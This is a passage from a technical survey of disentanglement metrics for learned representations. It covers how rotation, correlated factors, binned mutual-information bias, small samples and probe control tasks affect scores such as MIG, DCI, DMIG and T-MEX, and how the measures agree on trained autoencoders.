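Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a measure should not give a lower score to a perfect representation that has been rotated, because the factors are still separate and only the axes have changed. They would like a measure to find the right axes before scoring, and point out that unsupervised training usually cannot guarantee aligned axes. The normal factors above are an example. Rotating independent normal latents with equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged, so a training penalty that depends only on that distribution cannot favour the aligned version.

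The choice of factors can be arbitrary. If the factors are an object's horizontal and vertical positions, two latents that measure position along the diagonals describe the same plane equally well. Their disentanglement score would be 0, but it would be 1 if the experimenter had chosen the diagonal coordinates as the factors. This defence of mixed latents is much weaker for factors such as size and hue, whose sum has no natural meaning.

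The argument for counting rotation as a fault is that people often change or inspect latents one at a time. If two latents each mix size and hue, changing either one changes both the object's size and its hue. Someone who inspects them individually, as researchers do with neurons and sparse autoencoders, would find no latent for size alone. Chen and colleagues built MIG to penalise rotation for this reason. Zhang and Sugiyama's definition also excludes rotation because it requires each latent to depend only on its own factor.

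According to Joshi and colleagues, whether mixing counts as a failure depends on what the learning method is guaranteed to recover. Some theorems guarantee that a method recovers the factors up to their order and scale, and others only up to an invertible linear map. If the guarantee allows any invertible linear map, a rotated representation is a success, so a low DCI score is a false negative. The variance explained by a linear probe is then the appropriate measure, but it cannot distinguish an aligned representation from a rotated one.

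A measure that first searched for the best rotation would fall between these positions, but it would lose much of the distinction between disentanglement and informativeness, because rotating the latents to match known factors is itself a restricted form of linear regression. With ten latents, the search has 45 angles to adjust, so it could also find apparent alignment by chance in a small sample.

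It seems better to treat rotation as a fault of the individual latents, not of the whole representation, and to report a linear probe's error alongside the disentanglement score. If both are low, the representation contains the factors, but its axes do not line up with them. The probe's predictions can then replace the original latents as coordinates for the measured factors. Rotation therefore remains a problem mainly for someone who must work with the model's own neurons, which still mix the factors.

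## When the factors themselves are correlated

The factors in the examples so far have mostly varied independently, as the teapot's did, but in photographs of fruit, type and colour are correlated. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that a banana is usually yellow, sometimes green and rarely red, so a latent that encodes only the type of fruit also gives information about its colour. If disentanglement means that a latent has information about only one factor, then no latent that determines the type of fruit can be disentangled.

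Suppose half the fruits are bananas and half are strawberries. 90% of the bananas are yellow and the rest are red, and the strawberries have the opposite proportions. One latent stores the type and another stores the colour, both without error. Each latent has one bit of information about its own factor and 0.53 bits about the other. MIG is therefore 0.47, and DCI's disentanglement formula gives 0.07 when applied to these mutual information values, even though each latent stores exactly one factor. Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, object that MIG, SAP and Modularity were designed for independent factors and penalise information the factors share just as they penalise unwanted mixing.

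### Two correlated factors, step by step

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be normal factors with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The latents are $z_1=v_1+e_1$ and $z_2=v_2+e_2$, where the errors have variance 0.25 and are independent of everything else. The first latent depends on $v_1$ alone, but its covariance with $v_2$ is 0.8, so it explains $0.64/1.25=0.51$ of the variance of $v_2$. Its mutual information with $v_2$ is 0.52 bits, compared with 1.16 bits with $v_1$.

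A least-squares probe for $v_2$ has both latents as input, and its weights solve

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.8\\0.8&1.25\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $w_1=0.22$ and $w_2=0.66$, so the wrong latent gets a third as much weight as the right one. It helps the prediction because $z_2$ is noisy, and knowing roughly what $v_1$ is narrows down $v_2$. Changing the noise separates the two measures:

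| Noise variance | Information in $z_1$ about $v_1$ (bits) | Information in $z_1$ about $v_2$ (bits) | Weight of $z_1$ for $v_2$ | Weight of $z_2$ for $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 0.01 | 3.33 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |

Without noise, the regression weight on $z_1$ is zero, but the mutual information rises to 0.74 bits, which is the mutual information between the two factors. Mutual information correctly measures how much someone could infer about $v_2$ from $z_1$ in this population, but it does not show whether the model used $v_2$ to compute $z_1$. The regression weight is better evidence of this, but only if the other latents are accurate, because noise in $z_2$ can also give $z_1$ a nonzero weight.

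Mutual information can also fail to detect mixing. Let the noiseless latents be $z_1=v_1-0.8v_2$ and $z_2=v_2-0.8v_1$. Both depend on both factors, but $z_1$ is independent of $v_2$ because the subtraction exactly cancels the correlation. The mutual information matrix therefore indicates perfect disentanglement. A linear probe recovers $v_1$ as $(z_1+0.8z_2)/0.36$, and these nearly equal weights give a disentanglement score of 0.01, which correctly reflects the mixing.

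Each mixed latent also has a correlation of only 0.6 with its own factor. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove a general result of this kind for the linear transformation that best aligns each latent with its own factor under different constraints. Alignment is strongest with no constraint on how the latents relate to each other, weaker if the latents must be uncorrelated, and weakest if each latent must be uncorrelated with every factor but its own. For the two factors above and noiseless latents, the correlations between each latent and its own factor are 1, 0.89 and 0.60, respectively. Requiring a latent to have no information about other factors can therefore make it worse at encoding its own.

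### Clean and mixed latents under correlation

Joshi and colleagues argue that a score should depend only on the map from factors to latents, not on how the factors are correlated. They drew normally distributed factors with the same correlation between every pair and used rescaled copies as latents. With five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and the variance explained by a regression on all latents stayed near 1.

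MCC fails in the other direction, by giving high scores to mixed latents. If a latent is $v_1+\varepsilon v_2$ and the factors have correlation $\rho$, its correlation with $v_1$ is

$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is 0.89 for independent factors and 0.98 for $\rho=0.8$, although the latent mixes the factors in the same proportion in both cases. DCI disentanglement separated copies from mixtures better, but it was close to zero for any appreciable mixing. This makes a mixture hard to distinguish from a representation that has lost the factors altogether. Joshi and colleagues recommend explained variance when factors are correlated, although it cannot detect mixing, as in the example of the rotated latents.

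### Factors that are functions of one another

Correlated factors can still vary separately, but sometimes one factor determines another, as temperature determines resistance in Joshi and colleagues' circuit. They tested this case with $v_2=v_1^3$ and a perfect representation that copies each factor into its own latent.

With a tree probe, disentanglement falls below 1. Sorting the samples by $v_1$ or by its cube gives the same order, so a tree can split equally well on either latent when predicting either factor. If the trees divide the importance evenly, each of these two latents scores $1-\log 2/\log 5=0.57$ when there are five factors, and overall disentanglement is 0.83. With twenty factors, overall disentanglement is 0.98. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' finding that the dip shrank but did not disappear when they went from five factors to twenty, and that more samples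 did not remove it.

They correctly state that a linear probe can give a perfect score, but their argument wrongly treats a standard normal variable $v_1$ and its cube as uncorrelated. The covariance is $\mathbb{E}[v_1^4]=3$ and the variance of the cube is $\mathbb{E}[v_1^6]=15$, so the correlation is $3/\sqrt{15}=0.77$. The score is still 1 because each latent reproduces its own factor exactly, which leaves no error for the other latent to reduce. This result would not hold if the latents were noisy, as the worked example shows.

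Leaving out the latent for $v_2$ loses no information, since $v_1$ determines $v_2$. Joshi and colleagues removed this latent in a test with ten factors, and both DCI disentanglement and explained variance stayed near 1, as they should. The measures based on mutual information fell. MCC stayed at 1, but it scores only the matched pairs, so it also stayed at 1 when only one of ten independent factors remained.

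When a factor depends jointly on two others, as voltage does, its latent can be left out without losing information. None of the tested measures handled this case. Every score except MCC fell just as it did when the omitted factor was independent. A regression probe better suited to the relationship could succeed here, but mutual information between single latents and factors could not, because it is computed for one latent at a time.

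### Correlated training data

So far the latents have been fixed by hand. Correlation in the training data can also change what a model learns. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) showed this in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, a study of 4,260 image models. Their motivating example was foot length and body height, which vary together in people. In the experiments, they correlated one pair of factors in each dataset, such as an object's size and the azimuth from which it is seen.

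When two factors were strongly correlated, two latents typically encoded both, with one following their common trend and the other following departures from it. Feature importances from boosted trees showed the same mixing. A score of how hard the two factors were to separate rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the median for the other pairs stayed at about 0.09. Standard scores computed over all factors did not reveal the problem, presumably because it affected only one pair.

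The models' training favored mixing the factors. It assumes that the latents are independent, and Träuble and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a model with independent latents can match the distribution of data with correlated factors only if it mixes them. Later methods relax that assumption. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) gives each factor its own block of latents and trains each block to be independent of the others only once its factor is known. The clean latents of the worked example satisfy this condition, because once $v_1$ is known, $z_1$ varies only through its error.

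A low score on correlated data can therefore reflect either real mixing or the correlation between the factors. The most direct way to tell them apart is to compute the scores on test data in which the factors vary independently. In the worked example, this would reduce the information $z_1$ has about $v_2$ and its regression weight for $v_2$ to zero, whatever the noise. It would also reveal the mixing in $v_1-0.8v_2$, which would contain 0.36 bits of information about $v_2$ instead of none.

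*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains on correlated images but computes mutual information and DCI's prediction error on uncorrelated test sets. Methods that forced independence too broadly had low mutual information but high prediction error, because they had discarded useful information. Such test sets are easy to render but much harder to collect, since they would need, for example, as many red bananas as yellow ones.

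### Dependency-aware gaps

Watcharasupat and Lerch instead correct the score. Suppose each latent determines its own factor and is determined by it, and the latent for $v_2$ is the second most informative about $v_1$. The gap in MIG is then

$$I(z_1;v_1)-I(z_2;v_1)=H(v_1\mid z_2)-H(v_1\mid z_1)=H(v_1\mid v_2).$$

MIG divides this by $H(v_1)$, so it cannot reach 1 when the factors are dependent. The dependency-aware version, DMIG, divides by $H(v_1\mid v_2)$. For the fruit, this raises the score from 0.47 to 1. If the second latent is not assigned to any factor, DMIG still divides by $H(v_1)$.

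They tested DMIG on recordings of single musical notes, using two closely related properties of the sound, brightness and depth, as factors. Their autoencoder had 512 latents, two of which they trained to follow these properties. MIG stayed around 0.01 even when rank correlations showed that the latents followed their factors well. DMIG was much higher but exceeded 1, which they attribute partly to the fact that the entropy of continuous variables can be negative.

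DMIG can also exceed 1 for discrete factors. If the colour latent were pure noise, the type latent would share one bit more information with type than the colour latent does, and dividing by 0.47 would give a DMIG of 2.1 for type. Failing to encode colour would therefore improve the score for type. DMIG requires knowing which latent is meant for which factor, so it suits models trained with labels better than models whose latents have no assigned meaning.

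The documentation of Latte, a software library for evaluating latents, recommends MIG for independent factors and describes two more variants. DLIG measures the gap in mutual information between factors for one latent, again dividing by a conditional entropy. XMIG compares a factor's assigned latent only with latents assigned to no factor. This avoids penalising correlation between the factors but also ignores any mixing among the assigned latents.

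### Conditioning on the other factors

Another fix is to measure what a latent reveals about a factor when the other factors are already known. In the worked example, $I(z_1;v_2\mid v_1)$ is zero at every noise level, and $I(z_1;v_1\mid v_2)$ is 0.64 bits when the noise variance is 0.25. Linear regression can also condition on the other factors if it predicts the latent from the factors. It correctly gives $z_1=v_1+e_1$ weights of 1 and 0, and the mixed latent $v_1-0.8v_2$ weights of 1 and −0.8. A DCI probe predicts the factors from the latents, so it conditions on the other latents and is affected by their noise.

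Almudévar and Ortega build their definition of disentanglement on this kind of conditioning. Once a latent's own factor is known, the latent should give no information about the other factors or about nuisances, such as shadows in a photograph. And once the latent is known, the other latents should add nothing about its factor. They measure how nearly a latent meets these requirements with two ratios, where $x$ is the input:

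$$\text{minimality}_{ij}=\frac{I(z_i;v_j)}{I(z_i;x)},\qquad \text{sufficiency}_{ij}=\frac{I(z_i;v_j)}{I(v_j;x)}.$$

Minimality is the share of the latent's information that concerns the factor, and sufficiency is the share of the factor's information that the latent contains. After binning, the denominators of these shares are the entropies of the latent and the factor, respectively. The overall minimality score is the average of each latent's highest minimality, and the overall sufficiency score is the average of each factor's highest sufficiency. Both overall scores are 1 in the fruit example.

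In a test with four factors of five values each, Almudévar and Ortega varied how strongly the factors depended on each other and how much the latents mixed them. Only minimality and sufficiency reached 1 for unmixed latents at every level of dependence. MIG, SAP and Modularity did not reach their maximum when the factors were dependent, while DCI disentanglement and completeness hardly changed with the level of dependence.

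They then trained 36 autoencoders on each of three image datasets and evaluated them with up to three correlated pairs of factors, or with one factor related to all the others. As dependence increased, sufficiency kept a stable rank correlation with how accurately a random forest predicted factors from single latents, while the correlations of the other scores dropped. This is partly expected, because sufficiency itself measures how informative the best single latent is. The minimality result is more useful, because minimality was consistently related to a separate score of whether a latent stays constant when other factors change.

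Minimality also has a weakness, since harmless variation in a latent lowers it. If a latent encodes five equally likely values but spreads them evenly over 20 bins, its minimality is at most $\log 5/\log 20=0.54$. Almudévar and Ortega found that the number of bins made little difference in their first test, but the clean latents in that test took only five distinct values.

Almudévar and Ortega also disagree with Joshi and colleagues about whether a score should depend on the correlation between factors. Suppose one latent stores both the type and the colour of a fruit. Its minimality is 0.5 if type and colour are independent, but 0.68 with the proportions above. Almudévar and Ortega want this increase, because more of the latent's information now concerns type. Joshi and colleagues would count it as an error, because the map has not changed. Joshi and colleagues' requirement seems better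 for a model that will later be used on other data, where red bananas may be common, though minimality reasonably describes a latent within one population.

### Testing instead of scoring

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang et al., 2025) uses the same conditioning, but with a yes-or-no test for dependence instead of a measure of the amount of information. Its score, T-MEX, starts from a table of which latents should depend on which factors. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the latent is independent of the factor given all the other factors. T-MEX is the number of pairs where the result disagrees with the table, so lower is better. If two pairs should be independent, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and never misses a real dependence, a perfect representation has an expected score of at most 0.1.

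In one experiment, Yao and colleagues looked at a single latent meant to encode the first of three causally related factors. They compared a well-trained model, an undertrained one, and a copy of the first whose latent they had deliberately mixed with the other two factors:

| Model | T-MEX | Variance explained, first factor | Second factor | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
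| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The gap between the two largest values of variance explained is 0.20 for the well-trained model and 0.28 for the deliberately mixed one, so a gap score would rank them in the wrong order, but T-MEX ranks them correctly. T-MEX also tracked the error in estimates of a causal effect that used the latent to adjust for the first factor. In a second experiment on videos of ants, models with a T-MEX of 0 gave significantly less biased estimates of a treatment's effect than models with a T-MEX of 1.

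Joshi and colleagues found that T-MEX, rescaled so that 1 is best, stayed near 1 for perfect copies at every correlation they tried. But it returned no value with 50 samples, and they suggest using at least about 500. Yao and colleagues caution that the result depends on the choice of test, and that running many tests on the same samples requires a correction. Each test also gives only a yes or no, so with enough samples, a faint trace of a second factor would count as much as an equal mixture.

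Conditioning on the other factors fails when one factor determines another. If $v_2=v_1^3$, fixing $v_1$ also fixes $v_2$, so no test can find that a latent depends on $v_2$ given $v_1$. The same holds with $v_1$ and $v_2$ swapped. A perfect representation with one latent for each factor would therefore have a T-MEX of at least 2, because the test would miss both expected dependences.

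## Noise, small samples and baselines

Most examples so far used exact probabilities or large samples. In practice, a measure receives a finite list of latents and factor values, and it returns a number even if the two are unrelated.

### Scores for pure noise

Carbonneau and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of noise into a perfect copy of eight factors and averaged the scores over 100 random seeds. When only noise was left, most measures scored near 0, but DCI disentanglement and completeness were both above 0.3 when computed with the lasso.

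The lasso predicts nothing here, but it keeps some small weights that reflect chance correlations, and DCI's normalisation discards their absolute size. Without a penalty, eight weights fitted to noise would be of similar size, and DCI's formula would give about 0.12. The penalty removes the smaller weights, which makes the latent look more selective. If four equal weights remain in a row of eight, the latent scores $1-\log 4/\log 8=0.33$. More data would not fix this, because extra samples shrink all the chance weights by about the same factor. With the forest, noise scored near zero, presumably because the forest spreads its splits almost evenly over equally useless latents.

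At intermediate noise levels, the scores based on mutual information fell quickly. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this to noise pushing latents into neighbouring bins. But the true information falls too, as one can calculate from the fact that their factors and noise are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. With ten bins for the factor, its entropy is 3.32 bits, which limits MIG as follows:

| Share of noise $\alpha$ | True information (bits) | Highest possible MIG | Variance explained |
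|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.18 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

With 20% noise, a linear probe still explains 94% of the variance, but MIG falls by at least a third. Finer bins for the latent would not restore it. Each latent still depends on only one factor, so the drop comes from lost information rather than mixing. DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores were much less affected. Carbonneau and colleagues attribute this partly to probes ignoring noise, but they add that chance weights make DCI look more robust than it is.

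### Why binned information is too high

When two variables are unrelated, their mutual information is zero. A binned estimate of it cannot be negative, so any error makes the estimate too high.

The size of the error follows from the entropies. Suppose a variable falls into $K$ bins with probabilities $p_k$. The observed share $\hat p_k$ is correct on average and has variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. Since $-p\ln p$ curves downwards, this variation lowers the estimated entropy on average. Expanding to second order gives

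$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]\approx H-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2p_k}\cdot\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n}=H-\frac{K-1}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) sets out the full proof. Mutual information equals $H(z)+H(v)-H(z,v)$, and the joint entropy has $B_zB_v$ bins. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, combines the three errors:

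$$\mathbb{E}[\hat I]-I\approx\frac{-(B_z-1)-(B_v-1)+(B_zB_v-1)}{2n}=\frac{(B_z-1)(B_v-1)}{2n}\ \text{nats}.$$

With 20 bins per variable and 1,000 samples, the bias is $361/2000=0.18$ nats, or 0.26 bits. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which matter when a cell holds only 2.5 samples on average. Including them raises the bias to about 0.29 bits if all the cells are equally likely. The noise experiment could not have revealed this bias, because with ten bins and 20,000 samples it is only 0.003 bits.

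Repeating the measurement does not reveal this bias either. For independent variables, $2n\hat I$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(B_z-1)(B_v-1)$ degrees of freedom. In the example with 20 bins, the estimate's standard deviation is only 0.02 bits, so ten fresh samples would all give about the same positive estimate even though the true mutual information is zero.

How much estimation error changes a score depends on how the score summarises the mutual information matrix. If a latent has one bit of information about one factor and none about four others, adding 0.26 bits to every entry leaves the gap between its two largest entries at one bit but lowers its score under DCI's entropy formula from 1 to 0.18.

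The bias is also larger for factors with more values. With 20 bins for the latent and 1,000 samples, it is 0.01 bits for a yes-or-no factor and 0.26 bits for one with 20 values, so a latent of pure noise appears to encode the second factor. Impurity importance is similarly biased towards predictors with many categories. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, warn neuroscientists of the same problem. A neuron's spikes can form many more timing patterns than counts, so an uncorrected estimate can make timing look important when it is not.

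### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to subtract the bias given by the formula from the estimated mutual information, as *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) does before ranking pairs of variables. In Bâ's example, which groups drivers' ages into three classes and insurance claims into four, the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, but the bias with 100 samples is 0.03 nats, about three times as much.

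Alternatively, one can shuffle the factor's values across samples, recompute the mutual information many times and take the average as the bias. This needs no formula and works for any estimator, including nearest neighbours and probes. However, it measures the bias for unrelated variables, which can be far larger than the bias for related ones. If a latent copies a factor with 20 equally likely values, only 20 of the 400 cells can contain samples. The estimate is then about 0.01 bits too low, and subtracting the shuffled average would lower it by another 0.29 bits. Ince and colleagues' version of the formula avoids this overcorrection by counting only the cells that can occur, though one must estimate that number too.

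Extrapolation makes no such assumption about independence. One computes the information from all the samples, from halves and from quarters, then fits

$$\hat I(n)=I+\frac{a}{n}+\frac{b}{n^2}$$

and reads off $I$. Like the formula, this works only when most cells that can occur contain several samples.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how these estimates fail when there are too few samples. It divides a network's inputs into regions on which the network acts as a single linear function, and estimates how much an input's region reveals about its class. In settings with more than 0.3 regions per sample, the uncorrected estimate averaged 2.59 bits, and subtracting the formula's value gave an impossible −1.15. Three more elaborate corrections failed less visibly, barely moving the estimate from its maximum, the entropy of the class, when there were more than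 0.9 regions per sample. The estimates also varied least across training seeds where they were least accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.03 bits above 0.3 regions per sample, compared with 0.15 in well-sampled settings. A single latent divided into 20 bins has far fewer bins per sample than this, but the number rises quickly when conditioning on several latents at once.

Someone who only wants to know whether a latent and a factor are related may not need a correction. Bâ shows that subtracting a constant doesn't change a test if its threshold moves by the same amount. Corrections estimated from the data add variance, so Ince and colleagues advise testing with the uncorrected value.

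### Null encoders and sample size

Joshi and colleagues scored null encoders, whose latents are random numbers, while varying the numbers of latents, factors and samples. The variance a regression explains on held-out data stayed near zero throughout, because fitting noise does not help a probe predict new samples. DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated when there were many latents relative to samples, especially if there were few latents per factor. MIG and InfoMEC also gave scores clearly above zero.

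They describe the inflation as a small-sample effect that disappears with more data. For DCI this must depend on the probe, since the lasso scored above 0.3 on noise even with 2,500 samples per latent.

MCC did worst, because it picks the best-matching latent for each factor. It reached 0.83 on noise with half as many latents as samples. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio of latents to samples, $m/n$, determines the inflation, and call MCC unreliable when the ratio is above 0.1. Their approximation for the score on noise, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, does not support a fixed threshold, because at a ratio of one half it gives 0.57 for 5 latents and 10 samples but 0.11 for 500 latents and 1,000 samples. Computing the score on noise for the actual numbers of latents and samples is safer.

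They also varied the sample size from 50 to 5,000 with five factors. DCI disentanglement needed about 500 samples to stabilize and varied widely below 200. MIG also needed about 500 and returned no value at 50. Explained variance was nearly unbiased on noise, but it was the least stable score for curved latents at 50 samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. At that size, it was computed on ten test samples, the fifth of the data that was held out.

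Carbonneau and colleagues judged information-based scores more favorably, finding that they needed fewer samples than most others. They mixed the factors at random, setting about three quarters of the mixing weights to zero, and compared each score at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples with its value at 100,000. DCI with a random forest could still be off by 0.03 at 10,000 samples.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Carbonneau and colleagues tested no size between 100 and 1,000, so their results are consistent with a threshold of 500. Their latents were also mostly mixtures, for which the bias distorts MIG less. If the two best latents both carry information about a factor, the bias raises both entries and partly cancels in the gap, whereas for a clean copy it raises only the runner-up. With ten bins and eight latents that each copy one factor, MIG would be below 0.8 at 100 samples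 and about 0.98 at 1,000, although its true value is 1. This probably partly explains why MIG fell short of 1 for the perfect copies that Joshi and colleagues tested. Comparing a score with its value at 100,000 samples shows whether it has stabilized, but not whether the stable value is correct.

### Control tasks

Shuffled labels show what a probe scores by chance. They do not show how much of a good score comes from the probe memorising its training data, because memorised random labels are no help on new samples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed random labels that do carry over. They were predicting the part of speech of each word from the latents of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn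 these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus that on the control task:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached that accuracy mostly by memorising words. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two latents. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

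High accuracy on the control task may come from latents that identify words clearly rather than from a powerful probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after testing a probe that gives the language model a learned prompt. The probe reached 74% on a control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore best treated as a property of the probe and the latents together.

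For continuous factors, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets ten times and reports one minus the ratio of the probe's error on the real targets to its average error on the shuffled ones. This score is 0 for a probe that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect probe. The shuffling provides a chance baseline, not a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, because nothing links a shuffled target to its input.

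A baseline can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state of a language model will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control. With images, one could shuffle size labels only among objects of the same shape to check that a probe for size is not just detecting shape.

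### A procedure

These checks take little work once the code for the matrix exists:

1. **Check informativeness first.** Fit a probe for each factor on all the latents and record its error on new data. If it does no better than with shuffled labels, leave that factor out of the disentanglement and completeness scores, and report it as not found.
2. **Score a null encoder.** Replace the latents with random numbers, keeping the same numbers of latents and samples, and compute every score with the same bins and type of probe.
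3. **Score shuffled labels.** Shuffle the factors across samples at least 100 times, moving all the factors of a sample together. Unlike random latents, this preserves the correlations among the latents and among the factors, as well as any latents that are mostly zero. Keep the lasso penalty chosen for the real data, because a penalty chosen afresh on shuffled labels may set every weight to zero and leave DCI undefined.
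4. **Allow for the number of entries.** Ten latents and five factors make 50 entries, so testing each at the 5% level would pass two or three by chance. Compare each real entry with the largest entry in the same column of every shuffled matrix, before any normalisation, and use a 1% level for each of the five columns.
5. **Repeat over seeds.** Vary the probe's seed and the sample of inputs to see how uncertain the score is for one model. Train the model itself several times before claiming that one training method is better than another. Report the mean and standard deviation for each.
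6. **Report the whole matrix.** Give each factor's prediction error, the scores from steps 2 and 3, the number of bins and the type of probe alongside it. As Carbonneau and colleagues point out, a single score cannot show whether a model does badly on a few factors or equally badly on all of them.

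## How far the measures agree on trained image models

Nobody knows the correct score for a trained model, so the main available check is whether different measures rank models in the same order. Such agreement is weaker evidence than a test on latents constructed by hand, because two measures can agree when they share a fault or both respond to something other than disentanglement.

### More than 14,000 autoencoders

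In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended their 2018 study to eight image datasets. On each dataset they trained six kinds of variational autoencoder at six strengths of regularisation, with 50 random seeds per combination. This gave 14,400 models, all with ten latents. Four of the datasets are dSprites and three harder versions of it, which add random colours, a noisy background or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*. The other four show cars (Cars3D), rendered 3D shapes (Shapes3D), photographs of toys (SmallNORB) and photographs of a robot arm (MPI3D).

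They computed the scores from the means of the encoder's distributions. They estimated mutual information from 10,000 samples, using 20 bins, and obtained the DCI importances from boosted trees and the SAP entries from a linear classifier given one latent at a time. They then compared the model rankings from each score by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

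Most scores, including MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement, were strongly correlated on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, but only mildly correlated on the other five datasets. The main exception was Modularity, which had little relation to the other scores, perhaps because it gives full weight to latents that the model barely uses.

Two measures can correlate strongly over thousands of models and still disagree widely about individual ones. Locatello and colleagues compared two models trained on Shapes3D, with MIGs of 0.66 and 0.33. Their DCI disentanglement scores were in the opposite order, at 0.77 and 0.94. In images made by varying each latent, the two models seemed about equally disentangled, though the one with the lower MIG was arguably better.

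### Separating the matrix from the summary

To separate the effect of the filling from that of the summary, Locatello and colleagues filled the latent-factor matrix in three ways: with boosted-tree importance, with mutual information and with the performance of single-latent classifiers. They then applied every summary to every matrix. Four of the comparisons show why the published scores are hard to interpret:

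| Scores compared | Filling | Summary | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG and DCI disentanglement, as published | different | different | strong |
| MIG and SAP, as published | different | nearly the same | weaker |
| MIG and SAP, both computed from one matrix | same | nearly the same | strong |
| MIG and DCI disentanglement, both from one matrix | same | different | weaker |

As published, MIG agrees better with DCI disentanglement than with SAP, although MIG and SAP both take the gap between the top two entries of a column. When all three are computed from the same matrix, MIG agrees better with SAP. This follows almost directly from their definitions, which then differ only in that MIG divides by the factor's entropy. DCI completeness also agrees strongly with both on every matrix, which is more informative because it uses entropies instead of gaps. Completeness, MIG and SAP are all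 computed along columns, while DCI disentanglement is computed along rows.

MIG and SAP, as published, disagree mainly because they fill the matrix differently. Locatello and colleagues found that the single-latent classifiers produced many medium-sized entries, while the other two methods produced a few large ones. They suspect that this results from chance correlations and poor optimisation, because each classifier has to fit its thresholds to one latent.

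Another likely cause is that even a useless latent has an accuracy above zero. If a factor has four equally common values, guessing is right 25% of the time. Suppose one of ten latents determines this factor and the other nine are unrelated to it. The factor's column of accuracies then has one entry of 1 and nine of 0.25. The gap is 0.75, but DCI's completeness formula gives only 0.07. With mutual information, the nine entries would be zero and both summaries would give 1.

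When Locatello and colleagues kept the summary fixed and changed the matrix, the rankings generally differed, by an amount that depended on the dataset. The rankings changed less for the gaps of MIG and SAP than for DCI disentanglement and Modularity. Part of the reason may be that a constant added to every entry, like the bias in binned information, affects entropies but not gaps.

The choice of matrix also affects which factors appear to be mixed. Locatello and colleagues drew a link between a latent and a factor wherever the matrix entry exceeded a threshold, then recorded the threshold at which latents connected each pair of factors. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, object colour and object size appeared more entangled under boosted-tree importance, while azimuth and wall colour did under mutual information. On dSprites and its coloured version, the matrices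 consistently agreed on some of the factors that were hardest to separate, but they disagreed substantially on the noisy and *Scream* versions. Two matrices that both give a representation a good score could therefore lead to different conclusions about what is wrong with it.

Locatello and colleagues recommend applying DCI's summary to boosted-tree importance or mutual information, and ideally to both. The gaps were more stable, but stability is only useful if the score measures the right property, and a gap along a column cannot detect a latent that encodes two factors.

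They also offer a reason why scores for different properties agree as well as they do. The models they trained tended either to give each factor its own latent or to mix many factors across many latents. Less often, a model spread one factor over several latents of its own. Disentanglement and completeness are both high in the first case and both low in the second, so such models cannot distinguish the two properties well. Cases like the constructed examples, where one latent holds two factors and MIG is perfect, seem uncommon among these autoencoders. A different training method could make them common, and the correlations found here would then no longer apply.

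### Choosing a model by its score

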